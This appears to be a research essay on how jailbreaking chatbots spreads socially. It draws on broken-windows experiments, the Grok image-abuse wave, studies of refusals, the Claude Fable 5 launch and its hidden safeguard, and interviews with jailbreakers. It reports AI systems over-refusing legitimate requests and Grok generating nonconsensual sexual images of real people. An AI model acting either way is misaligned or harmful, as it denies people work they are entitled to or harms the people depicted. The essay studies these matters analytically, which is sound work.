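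| What people saw or heard | What they could do | Rule kept | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graffiti next to a sign forbidding it | drop a flyer | 33% | 69% |
| Bicycles locked to a fence despite a ban | slip through a closed entrance | 27% | 82% |
| Shopping carts left in a garage | drop a flyer | 30% | 58% |
| Illegal firecrackers | drop a flyer | 52% | 80% |
| Graffiti on the mailbox | steal the envelope | 13% | 27% |
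| Litter around the mailbox | steal the envelope | 13% | 25% |

The two columns show the percentage of people who broke the second rule when others had kept the first rule and when others had broken it.

Graffiti on a mailbox doesn't show how many people steal letters or whether they succeed. Keizer and his co-authors therefore propose a broader effect. In their account, people want to behave properly, but this wish competes with their desire for comfort and gain. Evidence that others have ignored a rule weakens the wish to behave properly, so people act out of laziness or greed more often. The researchers doubt that passers-by were judging their chances of being caught, because Groningen's police tolerate littering but not theft, so litter in the street is weak evidence of what happens to thieves.

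If the same applied to AI, jokes about getting a chatbot to swear could make readers more willing to use it for harassment. But the theft results, which would matter most for such a leap, are the weakest part of the evidence. Both comparisons rely on the same control group of 71 people. In the litter comparison, about 9 of those 71 people stole, against 18 of the 72 who saw litter. Keizer and colleagues report a test statistic of 3.545 and call the difference significant, although the standard cut-off is 3.84. Wicherts and Bakker (2014), in *Broken windows, mediocre methods, and substandard statistics*, point out that the observers knew what the researchers hoped to find, which could have biased their scoring, and that the team had no written scoring rules and did not check whether two observers would score the same act alike. They add that repeated testing made false positives more likely.

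Keuschnigg and Wolbring (2014), in *Disorder, Social Capital, and Norm Violation*, repeated two of the experiments in Munich and got similar results. Littering by dormitory residents rose from 35% to 54% when rubbish lay around the bicycle racks. But the littered week always came second, so some residents may have littered just because they were annoyed to find another flyer. Theft of an envelope lying in front of a mailbox rose from 13% to 20% when two wrecked bicycles stood nearby.

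Keuschnigg and Wolbring favour an explanation that Keizer's team had rejected, that disorder suggests nobody enforces the rules. To test it, they varied the money in the envelope. With five euros showing, disorder raised theft from 10% to 21%, but with 100 euros it made no difference. They reason that people rely on the cues around them when little is at stake and think harder about punishment when the stakes are high. Only 180 people encountered the 100-euro envelope, so the test could have missed a modest effect. Still, the result counts somewhat against Keizer's view that disorder weakens people's wish to behave properly, since that should matter at least as much when there is more to gain. If the Munich results carry over to chatbots, visible jailbreaks might make people more willing to get a chatbot to write a rude poem without affecting anyone who is considering a serious crime.

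It is uncertain whether people are right to expect less punishment in dirty places. In an experiment that the British Psychological Society described, an actor littered in front of bystanders, who challenged the actor in nearly 8% of cases when the surroundings were clean but in under 3% when they were dirty. A similar test in Seattle, with 576 trials, found no such difference. Somebody objected in 4.5% of trials whether or not the researchers had added litter and graffiti.

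The Seattle test was part of a larger project, which Lanfear, Matsueda and Beach describe in *Disorder and Social Control*. They also left envelopes showing a five-dollar bill near mailboxes and recorded what 3,481 passers-by did. Tidy and untidy surroundings each had 28 thefts, a rate of 1.6%. With so few thefts, the researchers could have missed a small effect, but they would very probably have detected a doubling like the one in Groningen. Disorder did make people less helpful, reducing the share who posted the envelope from 10.4% to 7.6%.

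*Revisiting Broken Windows* (Volker, 2017) is the broadest test of the Groningen experiments, with 84 field experiments on 12,528 people in 33 neighbourhoods. Signs of disorder had a smaller effect than the original work suggested, and the effect varied with the neighbourhood and the person. The evidence suggests that seeing a minor rule broken makes people somewhat more likely to break it too, but whether this also leads them to commit more serious offences remains doubtful.

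Some of the scepticism about this research concerns the broader "broken windows" theory, which James Q. Wilson and George Kelling proposed in 1982. It holds that visible disorder leads to further disorder and crime in a neighbourhood. A Northeastern University team combined nearly 300 studies and found little evidence that neighbourhood disorder causes crime (Northeastern University, 2019). The team's *How Broken Windows Do—and Do Not—Matter* (Scholars Strategy Network) adds that support for the theory came disproportionately from studies with weak designs, many of which ignored residents' income and status. These findings are strong evidence against using graffiti to explain a city's crime rate, but they have less bearing on what someone does with a flyer a minute after seeing litter.

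### Did they copy, or were they alike to begin with?

Online, people choose much of what they see. Someone who enjoys breaking rules will look for a forum full of rule-breakers, so readers of jailbreak posts could use more jailbreaks than other people even if the posts influenced nobody. It is similarly unclear whether friends who cheat in a multiplayer game influenced each other. One of them may have taught the others, or they may have become friends because they were all willing to cheat to win.

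Shared circumstances can also look like influence. In Munich, Keuschnigg and Wolbring watched people arrive alone at a red pedestrian light on an empty road. When another pedestrian was crossing on red, 45% crossed too, compared with 18% otherwise. But only 29 people saw someone else cross. The pedestrians they saw were ordinary passers-by, so both people may have had the same reason to cross, such as being in a hurry after getting off the same late bus.

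A game's records can help researchers test whether meeting cheaters leads players to cheat. Researchers can check whether a player began cheating before or after meeting a cheater. They can also keep the record of who played whom, randomly reassign the cheating among players many times, and count how often someone in the shuffled records starts cheating soon after meeting a cheater. If this happens much more often in the real records, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. The test is most convincing when the game's software matches strangers, because the players didn't choose the cheaters they met. It works less well for friends, who are likely to resemble each other regardless of who cheated first.

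The online game Tensor Trust, in which players attack language models, provides a cleaner comparison. Its players reused attacks that had beaten them far more often than similar attacks they had never faced. A player's appetite for attacking is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. Players mostly ignored attacks that had nearly beaten them, which suggests that seeing a method work matters in its own right.

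The game is weaker evidence about the other two beliefs, because its rules allowed attacks. The players were also victims who may have wanted revenge, unlike people who only read a forum.

### The Grok wave of December 2025 and January 2026

Users of the social network X can address Grok, xAI's chatbot, in public. In December 2025, many of them began asking it to undress women and girls in photographs. They did this "directly on their X feeds and in their replies", as 404 Media reported in *Grok's AI Sexual Abuse Didn't Come Out of Nowhere* (2026), and Grok posted the altered pictures publicly. Anyone who opened such a thread saw the wording of the request and the resulting picture, could infer that others were doing the same, and could easily copy the request.

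Users who asked Grok for sexual images of real people without their consent were breaking rules, even though Grok carried out many of the requests as worded. Publishing such images, including AI-generated ones, had been a crime in the United States since 2025. xAI's policies prohibited harassment, but *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) found that they made users responsible for what Grok produced and didn't explain how the model would recognise or block such requests.

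Indicator collected three attempts to measure the wave, and they differ in what they measured:

- The researcher Genevieve Oh counted sexually suggestive images that Grok posted on X over a 24-hour period. Indicator gives her total as about 6,700.
- Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated material, looked for images that appeared to sexualise someone without consent. In the stream of images it observed on December 31, it found roughly one a minute, which it called a conservative estimate.
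- Another researcher catalogued almost 500 cases.

One image a minute would make 1,440 in a day, far fewer than Oh's total, but the two figures needn't conflict, because Oh's category was broader and the count depends on whether consensual images are included. Adult performers had started asking Grok to undress their own pictures to attract attention, and by the second week of January Indicator thought they accounted for a sizable part of what was visible. None of the three figures measures how many people were making requests, so a small number of very active accounts may have produced a large share of the images.

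The company sent users mixed signals about punishment. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, warned that people who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. On January 7 and 8, he also posted or shared at least 30 messages celebrating Grok's growing audience and its features. On January 9, X restricted some of the image features to paying users. Officials in Australia, Britain, France, Germany and India had threatened action, and the restriction didn't satisfy them.

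Some experienced abusers disliked the publicity. Indicator quotes a Telegram user who complained that so many people using Grok under women's posts would ruin it for everyone and that it "should be done in private groups". Like the Discord members who wanted jailbreaks kept off public sites, this user objected only to doing it in public. Others didn't depend on Grok. Wired found people using Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to make similar pictures. Indicator expected the requests on X to die down as the trend passed and removals caught up. Because it made this forecast in the middle of the wave, the forecast can't show whether the restriction worked.

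The requests in the wave came close together and took much the same form, often asking for a bikini. Imitation could explain this pattern, since each success gave onlookers an example to follow, but so could a change in the product that made the images easier for everyone to get at once. According to CNN's reporting, which Indicator cites, the wave followed a meeting at which Musk had complained about the restrictions on Grok's image and video tools. Demand also predated the wave. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, trace the practice back to December 2017, when Reddit users were making fake nude pictures of celebrities with face-swapping software. Some people who joined in on X may have wanted such images for years and found an easier way to make them.

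X could do much to settle this by using its own records to compare users whose feeds happened to show them a successful request with similar users whose feeds didn't, and checking which group made more such requests over the following days. Comparing users who had seen a success with users who had seen a public refusal would be better still, because both groups would know that people were asking, but only the first would have reason to think that asking worked.

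Even clear evidence of imitation would apply only partly to jailbreaks. A user who typed a plain request under a photograph needed no special method or patience, and had no reason to think the request defeated a safeguard. The case shows how public misuse can look when a system allows it, but it can't show that seeing other people's jailbreaks makes users willing to get around a refusal, because many of the people involved were never refused.

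### What people believe about other AI users

Seeing others do something influences people partly through their estimates of how common it is, so researchers would ideally measure those estimates. The British survey of chatbot users didn't ask respondents how many other people they thought had tried to get past a refusal. A survey of students could ask whether they use AI tools that their course forbids and how many of their classmates they think do. If the students who used the tools also gave the highest estimates, peer influence would be one explanation, but they might also assume that others behave as they do, or find it comforting to believe that everyone breaks the rule. Asking for the estimate at the start of term and about use at the end would help distinguish between these explanations, though the two could still be linked because students have friends like themselves.

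An experiment would be more convincing, but none of those described above changed what people believed about jailbreaking. Researchers could ask new participants to guess what share of weekly users in the British survey had tried to get past a refusal, then tell a randomly chosen half of them the answer, 25%. Every participant would then use a chatbot that wrongly refuses a harmless request, and the researchers would record who tries to get around the refusal. If beliefs about others matter, people who guessed 70% should give up more often if they were told the true figure than if they were told nothing. People who guessed 5% should give up less often if they were told, because they would have learned that bypassing is more common than they had thought.

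## Why refusals lose respect

Some people leave a safeguard alone even though they know others bypass it, because they assume it is there for a good reason. They may stop assuming this after it blocks something harmless or after they see enough strangers laugh at it.

### How one refusal becomes a shared joke

Suppose Ana, the novelist whose poisoning scene a chatbot refused to write, posts a screenshot of the refusal on the forum she found. The screenshot doesn't show her earlier messages, which may have triggered the safeguard, or the dozens of scenes the chatbot wrote for her without any trouble. To readers, the chatbot seems to have mistaken a novelist for a murderer. They laugh, and somebody posts a sillier example. Nobody defends the refusal, because in this case it was wrong. By the end of the thread, many readers have concluded that the safeguard itself is foolish, though they have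 only seen evidence that this refusal was.

The screenshots of refusals that users post on a forum can be misleading. Suppose that in one week a chatbot wrongly refuses 100 of 10,000 harmless requests and also refuses all ten dangerous requests it receives. If one in 20 of the wrongly refused users posts a screenshot, and the people with dangerous requests post nothing, the forum gets five screenshots, all of mistakes. Readers can't tell from these that the chatbot answered 99% of harmless requests or that it refused any dangerous ones.

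The jokes also discourage members who think the safeguard is sensible from saying so. This could produce pluralistic ignorance, where many members privately accept the safeguard but wrongly assume that most others don't. Even if nobody in the thread recommends a bypass, anyone who posts one later will find an audience that already thinks bypassing the safeguard is justified.

Researchers have studied the start of this sequence, when a chatbot refuses somebody, much more closely than what happens after the screenshot.

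### What people make of different refusals

*"As an AI Language Model, I Cannot"* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways for a chatbot to refuse a request. According to a summary in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), participants found brief denials more frustrating, and less useful, appropriate and relevant, than denials that gave information or pointed to something else.

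Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, adapted three of those responses and added one of their own. They recruited 480 people in the United States, who rated 3,840 responses. Each participant put two prepared questions to each of four mock chatbots. The researchers supplied a harmless motive for one question and a malicious motive for the other. A participant might ask how vaccines work while pretending to be either a medical student or someone writing a speech full of false claims about vaccines. Some participants got full answers when their motive was harmless and refusals when it was malicious. For the others, it was the reverse.

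The refusals came in four kinds. A flat refusal gave no reason, and an explained refusal gave one. A redirection declined the request but suggested something related. A partial answer gave general information and left out anything the user could act on, without mentioning the omission. The table shows the average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7, implied by the published estimates.

| Response | Satisfaction | Frustration | Ethically appropriate | Transparent | Would use again |
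|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 | 2.3 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Partial answer | 4.1 | 3.4 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Explained refusal | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Redirection | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Flat refusal | 2.1 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 2.5 |

A flat refusal lowered satisfaction by about 3.5 points compared with a full answer, while a partial answer lowered it by 1.4. Giving a reason made a refusal seem much more transparent but only slightly more satisfying, presumably because participants still didn't have the answer.

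Zheng and colleagues conclude that the user's motive barely mattered. The type of response explained 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found it, while motive alone explained less than 0.1%. But adding up the published estimates for each group shows a difference that matters when harmless requests are refused by mistake. People rated a flat refusal about one point less appropriate when their assigned motive was harmless than when it was malicious. The gap was about 0.6 points for an explained refusal, and it slightly reversed for a partial answer. The researchers report the opposite for refusals, that people with malicious motives reacted worse, but they base this on individual coefficients whose effects their design can't separate.

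Participants asked mild questions about the benefits of a balanced diet, classic jokes or making a fire without matches. Almost any refusal of such a question looks absurd, whatever the reason. The results are therefore better evidence of how people react to false positives than of how they react when a chatbot won't write malware.

Partial answers are popular, but the researchers define them as deliberately vague and say they create an illusion of compliance. Participants still rated them about as transparent as refusals that openly gave a reason. They were judging a single reply and had no way of knowing that something was missing. Someone who found out later might well feel deceived, though the study didn't measure that.

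It also didn't measure what people did next. Participants couldn't rephrase the question, look for a jailbreak or complain to a friend. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of mental health support, instead treats a refusal as an experience that develops during an interaction, which is closer to how a grudge would form.

### How chatbots word a refusal

To study how models word their refusals, Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. They used another model, GPT-5.5, to classify the 3,200 responses under a scheme they had checked against human coders. The models declined 77% of the requests. They gave a moral reason, such as the harm or illegality of the request, in 70% of those refusals and no reason in 23%. They cited their own rules in 6% and a lack of ability in 1%.

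A refusal that cites a rule puts the responsibility on the company, while one that gives a moral reason puts it on the person asking. A moral reason seems fair when someone wants help with a violent crime, but it accuses an innocent person of wrongdoing when the safeguard has made a mistake. Li and colleagues used only harmful requests, so they couldn't measure how often innocent users get a lecture. They did find that about 40% of refusals concerning suicide and self-harm contained a negative judgment of the request, which could hurt the person asking. Some replies to violent or sexual requests expressed concern for the user in a way that implied mental illness.

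The refusals were also blunt, and none of the models softened them with hedging. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0% and 4%. Still, 55% of refusals offered help with something else and 39% provided an alternative. Li and colleagues suspect that moral criticism shames or provokes users, but they didn't test how people react to the refusals.

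Models sometimes refuse even when the user has the better moral argument. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison (2026) asked models for help getting around rules that don't deserve obedience, such as rules imposed by an illegitimate authority, deeply unjust or absurd rules, and rules that warranted an exception in the case at hand. The 18 model configurations refused 75.4% of 14,650 such requests, including requests that raised no separate safety concern. In 57.5% of cases, the models engaged with the reasons against the rule and still declined to help.

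Unlike a filter that misreads a novelist, the chatbot discusses the user's argument and then refuses her anyway, so she may conclude that no argument would have worked. A developer could reply that a chatbot often has only the user's word that a rule is unjust, and that people also call rules unjust when they just find them inconvenient. That is a better reason to ask questions or help with an appeal than to refuse three-quarters of the time.

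### Three explanations and what each predicts

Three theories from psychology and criminology distinguish several reasons why a user who has lost respect for a safeguard might bypass it. All three long predate chatbots and came from studies of people dealing with other people or institutions.

In *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966), the psychologist Jack Brehm argued that when people lose a freedom they believe they have, or feel it is threatened, they become motivated to restore it and find the forbidden option more attractive. Applied to chatbots, the theory predicts that a refusal will make users want the blocked answer more. The effect should be strongest for people who used to get such answers and feel entitled to them. People who never expected an answer should react little, since they haven't lost a freedom they thought they had.

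In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler argued that people obey the police and the courts largely because they regard these authorities as legitimate, and that they judge legitimacy by how fairly they are treated, even when a decision goes against them. People care whether the authority let them explain themselves, was consistent, treated them with respect and had motives they could trust. If users judge developers in the same way, a refusal after a fair hearing should damage a developer's legitimacy less than an arbitrary one.

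*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026) describes tests in which researchers added a claim of legal authority to harmless requests. This should have given the four small downloadable models they tested a reason to help, but the models refused more often. Users who honestly explain themselves to such a model learn that they would have done better to say nothing. Bigger models may do better, since several that Zheng and colleagues tested often complied with a mild question when the user gave a harmless reason.

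Refusals can also lose respect when they are inconsistent. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models to reproduce Wikipedia text on 421 social issues. GPT-4.1's refusals of text about Israel rose substantially in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion early that September. OpenAI had not announced either change. The researchers note political events around the same time but don't establish a connection. A user who got an answer in July and a refusal in September would see only that the rule had changed without explanation.

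The criminologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza asked in 1957 how young offenders could break rules that they otherwise accepted. Their answer, in *Techniques of Neutralization*, was that offenders excuse the act in advance, which protects them from guilt. They identified five kinds of excuse, and each has an obvious equivalent among chatbot users:

- *Denying responsibility*: the filter left me no choice.
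- *Denying injury*: it's only text.
- *Denying the victim*: a company this arrogant has it coming.
- *Condemning the condemners*: the developer does worse things itself.
- *Appealing to higher loyalties*: my readers, patients or research come first.

A mocking thread supplies these excuses ready-made. The theory predicts that they will most affect people who disapprove of bypassing, because people who see nothing wrong with it have no guilt to relieve. A weakness of the theory here is that an excuse may be true. A nurse who says the filter left her no choice but to get a safe dosage another way may be describing what happened.

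Researchers could distinguish the three explanations by having a chatbot refuse a harmless request, changing one circumstance at a time, and counting how many people try to get around the refusal.

| Circumstance | Reactance | Legitimacy | Neutralization |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot used to answer such requests | more bypassing | little change if the company explained the new rule | little change |
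| Users can appeal and get a fair hearing, but still get no answer | little change | less bypassing | somewhat less, because one excuse is gone |
| Users first read that bypassing hurts nobody | little change | little change | more bypassing, mainly among people who disapprove of it |

None of the studies of refusals described so far ran such a test. The ratings Zheng and colleagues collected fit both reactance and legitimacy, since a person can be frustrated about losing an answer or about how the chatbot treated her. The reasons people gave in the British survey are also ambiguous. Curiosity about a chatbot's limits looks a little like reactance, but people are also curious about things nobody has forbidden.

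Tyler's theory may also apply to chatbots less well than it appears to, because users can switch to a competitor more easily than people can move away from their local police. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, a flat refusal cut people's stated willingness to use the chatbot again from 5.5 to 2.5. If refused users left, a company with foolish safeguards would lose customers without necessarily turning them into jailbreakers.

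### What users object to

The most common-sense complaint about refusals is that some are false positives. Dai and colleagues recorded refusal rates between 1.2% and 3.9% across the systems they monitored, even though the models were only asked to repeat text from Wikipedia. Such refusals protect hardly anyone, because the user can open the article.

Users also object that a company has no right to decide what an adult may read or write. This argument is strong when only the user bears the risk, or when the request is for fiction like Ana's. It is weaker when a mistake would harm somebody else. A person has a good claim to read about the dangers of a drug he intends to take, but his autonomy doesn't entitle him to assistance in tracking an ex-partner.

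Other complaints concern lost work. A mistaken refusal can delay a scientist's work more than a novelist's, because the knowledge behind a treatment often overlaps with the knowledge behind a weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, whose development required scientists to isolate toxic components of snake venom. A safeguard that blocks questions about toxins would have hindered that research.

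*Ignore All Previous Instructions* (Day, Jezierska and Woodgate, 2026) argues, without data of its own, that getting around a model's instructions can even serve the public by exposing propaganda accounts as bots. In that case, though, the user is mostly overriding a propagandist's instructions rather than a developer's safeguard, so the example does little to justify bypassing safeguards.

These objections support some kinds of bypassing better than others. A user who privately rewords a harmless request to get past a mistaken refusal has harmed nobody. If she posts a method that works for many requests, she gives it to everyone who reads the forum. She doesn't know their motives, and some of them may be people the safeguard was meant to stop.

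### The developers' reply

Developers answer that they can't block rare but catastrophic misuse without also blocking some harmless requests. Simple arithmetic partly supports them. Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 questions about biology, of which ten are dangerous. Its safety classifier catches nine of the ten and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It therefore blocks about 1,000 harmless requests along with the nine dangerous ones, so more than 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless. Nearly everyone who complains about being blocked is right to say that they meant no harm, even though the classifier is working well.

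Whether the blocking is worthwhile depends on the stakes. The classifier in this invented example inconveniences about 111 innocent people for each dangerous request it stops. That is easily justified if the danger is a biological weapon, but not if it is a rude poem. If the dangerous user can reword his request or get the same help from another product, the blocking also provides less protection than this ratio suggests.

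Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, is much better at biology and at finding weaknesses in software than the company's earlier public models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set its classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless. It calls these requests a "safety margin". The margin makes the classifiers less likely to miss a dangerous request. It also limits the harm from some jailbreaks, because a bypass that gets only slightly past the classifier reaches material that was probably harmless anyway. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and acknowledged that this would frustrate users.

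Serious attackers disguise their requests as ordinary research, so a developer can't rely on asking people why they want an answer. This weakens the case for a fair hearing, at least on the most dangerous subjects.

But later changes to the biology safeguard complicate the claim that its false positives were necessary for safety. On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it, cutting biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests and research that could be used for good or harm. Most of the fallbacks could therefore have been avoided with more time. The company says that waiting would have delayed the model by weeks or months, so the mistaken blocks in June were largely a result of launching earlier. Many users might have accepted them in exchange for earlier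 access to the model for everything else, but that is a different trade-off from the one between false positives and safety in the arithmetic. A company that cites the risk of weapons to explain every mistaken block invites ridicule when it fixes most of them two months later.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

On launch day, Anthropic warned that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. If a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead, and the user would see a notice. For the time being, most requests about biology and chemistry would trigger these fallbacks. The company expected them in fewer than 5% of sessions.

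That small share of sessions could still affect a large share of users. If every session had a 5% chance of a fallback, someone who used the model 20 times would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one. In practice, fallbacks must have been concentrated among people asking about the blocked subjects, so a biologist would have seen them often while some users would never have seen one.

The safeguards' mistakes were easy to find. The day after the launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the older model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. The question got a normal answer by the time the article appeared, but a screenshot of the mistake would have been just as funny after the fix. Even Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, wrote on X that the safeguards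 were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

The loudest complaints were about another safeguard, which applied to requests to help build the most advanced language models. Anthropic described it in the system card, a 319-page document about the model's testing and safety. In the original passage, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, Anthropic said that this safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make its answers less effective, for example by altering the request or adjusting the model's internal workings. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

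Goldman (2026) collected reactions to the policy in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for the research it was obstructing elsewhere. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, mocked the company with an invented refusal: "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you."

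Neyshabur's joke misrepresented the hidden safeguard, which Anthropic had aimed at work such as building the systems that train large models. But the joke was funny, and people could share it without a screenshot as evidence. Readers who passed it on could end up believing that Fable 5 secretly refused to help with cancer research. Their opinion of the safeguard would then depend on what critics imagined as well as on what it did.

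Anthropic gave way within two days. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Goldman. In a statement on its developer account on X, which Willison reproduced, Anthropic promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 starting that week. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), revised on June 11, records the change. It keeps the restriction, explaining that Anthropic worries about speeding up competitors who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards.

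In its statement on X, Anthropic also explained why it had hidden the safeguard. Users who can see that a safeguard has blocked them can keep adjusting their requests until one gets through, so a visible safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, with very few false positives. Anthropic warned that false positives might increase as it refined the classifiers. Its critics had in effect chosen to see when they were blocked, even if more of the blocks were mistaken.

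That choice makes sense once people know about the hidden safeguard. A visible fallback affects only the person who gets one. If Anthropic could weaken an answer without notice, any user working on AI would have to wonder whether each disappointing reply had been weakened, even though 9,997 out of 10,000 requests were unaffected. The participants who liked partial answers in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues didn't have this worry, because nobody had told them that the answers were deliberately incomplete. A developer that chose vague answers over honest refusals because of those ratings could face the same backlash.

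The reversal also lets us roughly compare two of the explanations, because Anthropic changed the procedure but kept the restriction. If critics mainly resented losing access, they should have stayed angry, and if they mainly resented the secrecy, they should have calmed down. Willison welcomed the visible notices but wanted the company to drop the restriction entirely. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defended Anthropic's right to restrict such work and called the secrecy a serious mistake that the company had since fixed. These reactions suggest that procedure mattered a good deal, as Tyler's theory predicts, but two bloggers are too few to test the theory.

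Even the wider outcry is weak evidence of what users thought. People with a grievance are more likely to post on X than people without one, and journalists quote the most striking posts. Most of the people Goldman quotes work in AI research or policy, so they had more reason than most users to care about limits on AI research. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who studies AI, wrote about how well the model performed and didn't focus on the restrictions. Nobody surveyed a representative group of Fable 5 users before and after the change, and an export-control order took the model offline on June 12, before anyone could see whether the visible notices had restored any respect.

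## The few people who start and supply the practice

Most people who read a jailbreak forum never post a jailbreak, so a small part of the audience supplies the forum's methods and jokes. In 2023 only 28 accounts kept refining and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days. People like these may lead others to see bypassing safeguards as normal, or they may just be the most visible members of a crowd that already saw it that way.

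### Norm entrepreneurs

In *Social Norms and Social Roles* (1996), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "norm entrepreneur" for a person who tries to change a group's norms. In his account, people's choices depend on the value of each option in itself, its effect on their reputation and its effect on how they see themselves. People may therefore follow a norm they dislike because they fear what others would think. If many people do this, a norm entrepreneur can achieve a great deal with little effort. Speaking up shows the others that they aren't alone, and each person who joins makes it easier for the next.

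Suppose most members of a writers' forum privately find a chatbot's refusals silly but think it would look bad to say so. A respected member then posts that she got around a refusal and isn't sorry. She hasn't shared a new method, but the next person now risks less by agreeing with her. If most members really think the refusals are sensible, they scold her for the same post. Norm entrepreneurs should therefore do best where people are already discontented, which makes it hard to know how much of a change they caused.

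The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink worked the idea into a life cycle in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). They were explaining how governments came to accept norms such as votes for women and limits on warfare, and they described three stages:

- *Emergence*: norm entrepreneurs, who mostly act from conviction, persuade a first group of states.
- *Cascade*: after a tipping point, other states follow quickly, mainly because they want to be seen as legitimate and respectable members of the international community. Finnemore and Sikkink thought this rarely happened before about a third of all states had adopted the norm.
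- *Internalization*: people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it, and officials and professionals apply it as routine.

The ban on anti-personnel landmines is one example of a cascade. About 60 states supported it by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December.

The theory fits forums badly. States are few and easy to count, so researchers can say when a third of them have adopted a norm. Nobody knows how many people read a forum, and where posts are anonymous, nobody can tell whether ten posts come from ten people or one. States also commit publicly by signing treaties, whereas a chatbot user can start bypassing safeguards without telling anyone.

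A bigger difference is that forum members who dislike the jokes can leave, while a government that dislikes a new norm still has to deal with the governments that accept it. If a forum that once argued about bypassing safeguards now unanimously approves of it, its members may have changed their minds, or the doubters may have left. Only a change of minds would be a cascade in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense. Internalization is also hard to recognise in a place without laws or professional training. The nearest equivalent might be new members who bypass safeguards without anyone having told them it was all right.

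### Who does what, and for what reward

Finnemore and Sikkink's norm entrepreneurs argue for a cause, but much of the work that keeps a jailbreak community going involves no argument. Different people may do that work for different reasons.

| Role | What the person supplies | Likely rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Finder | a new bypass, usually after many failed attempts | fun, and credit for being first |
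| Teacher | explanations, guides and answers to questions | thanks and standing in the group |
| Advocate | reasons why bypassing is right or admirable | conviction and an audience |
| Curator | a collection of other people's methods, often ranked | reputation, and sometimes a career |
| Seller | access to the finished result, or a link to it | money or free use of a product |

Only the advocate is a norm entrepreneur in the strict sense. The others can change norms without meaning to. A teacher who answers many questions makes the practice look common, and a curator who publishes vote totals makes it look popular. One person may be a finder, a teacher and an advocate in the same post by sharing a new bypass, explaining it and arguing that it advances freedom.

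### Twenty-eight people who tested the limits

The best evidence about what such people want comes from *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), an interview study of 28 people who deliberately made language models misbehave. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, and averaged nearly an hour. The researchers began with the people most active in public discussions of jailbreaks and asked each of them to suggest others (snowball sampling). Some participants were researchers or engineers at companies such as Microsoft and Google, one was an artist, and one did inventory at a cannabis farm. Nearly all were men. The researchers had approached twelve people who weren't, but only four agreed to an interview.

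Most participants circumvented AI safeguards for fun. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Curiosity was another common motive, and one participant described being "trapped for an hour or two" by a question he hadn't meant to investigate. Many said they also worried about what AI might do if nobody tested it openly. One of them wanted the public to see that the head of OpenAI didn't have his company's systems under control.

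Participants had outside rewards too. Some tested models for a living, and one who didn't said he wanted to be hired to do it. Many mentioned the social credit they got for adding something good to the discussion. One had written a post that about 100,000 people saw. Another, who used to perform improvised comedy, said that publishing the results and answering replies was part of the play.

The community was small and friendly. One participant thought that "at most like a dozen people on Twitter" were active, and that they riffed on each other's ideas as improvisers do. Participants were careful to give credit. One man, whose blog post had become a well-known collection of jailbreaks, insisted that he had found hardly any of them himself. Only one participant recalled being criticized for posting jailbreaks, and that happened once, when someone thought he was helping to create a craze. People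 in this group seem to have enforced a norm about giving credit more actively than any norm about respecting safeguards.

The interviewees didn't yet agree on what to call the activity. Six called it prompt engineering and only two called it jailbreaking, and together they used at least 18 other terms, including alchemy and spellcasting. This suggests that the practice was at something like Finnemore and Sikkink's first stage when the interviews took place, before people had agreed on a name, let alone on what was right.

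Inie and colleagues conclude that the activity is non-malicious, but this follows partly from how they defined it. They chose to study people who share jailbreaks openly, and they named the activity "red teaming", a term that implies good intentions. Someone who used a jailbreak to write threats would have had little reason to post about it or agree to an interview. They also acknowledge that participants were unlikely to tell them about anything illegal. Snowball sampling narrows the group further, since people tend to recommend acquaintances who think as they do.

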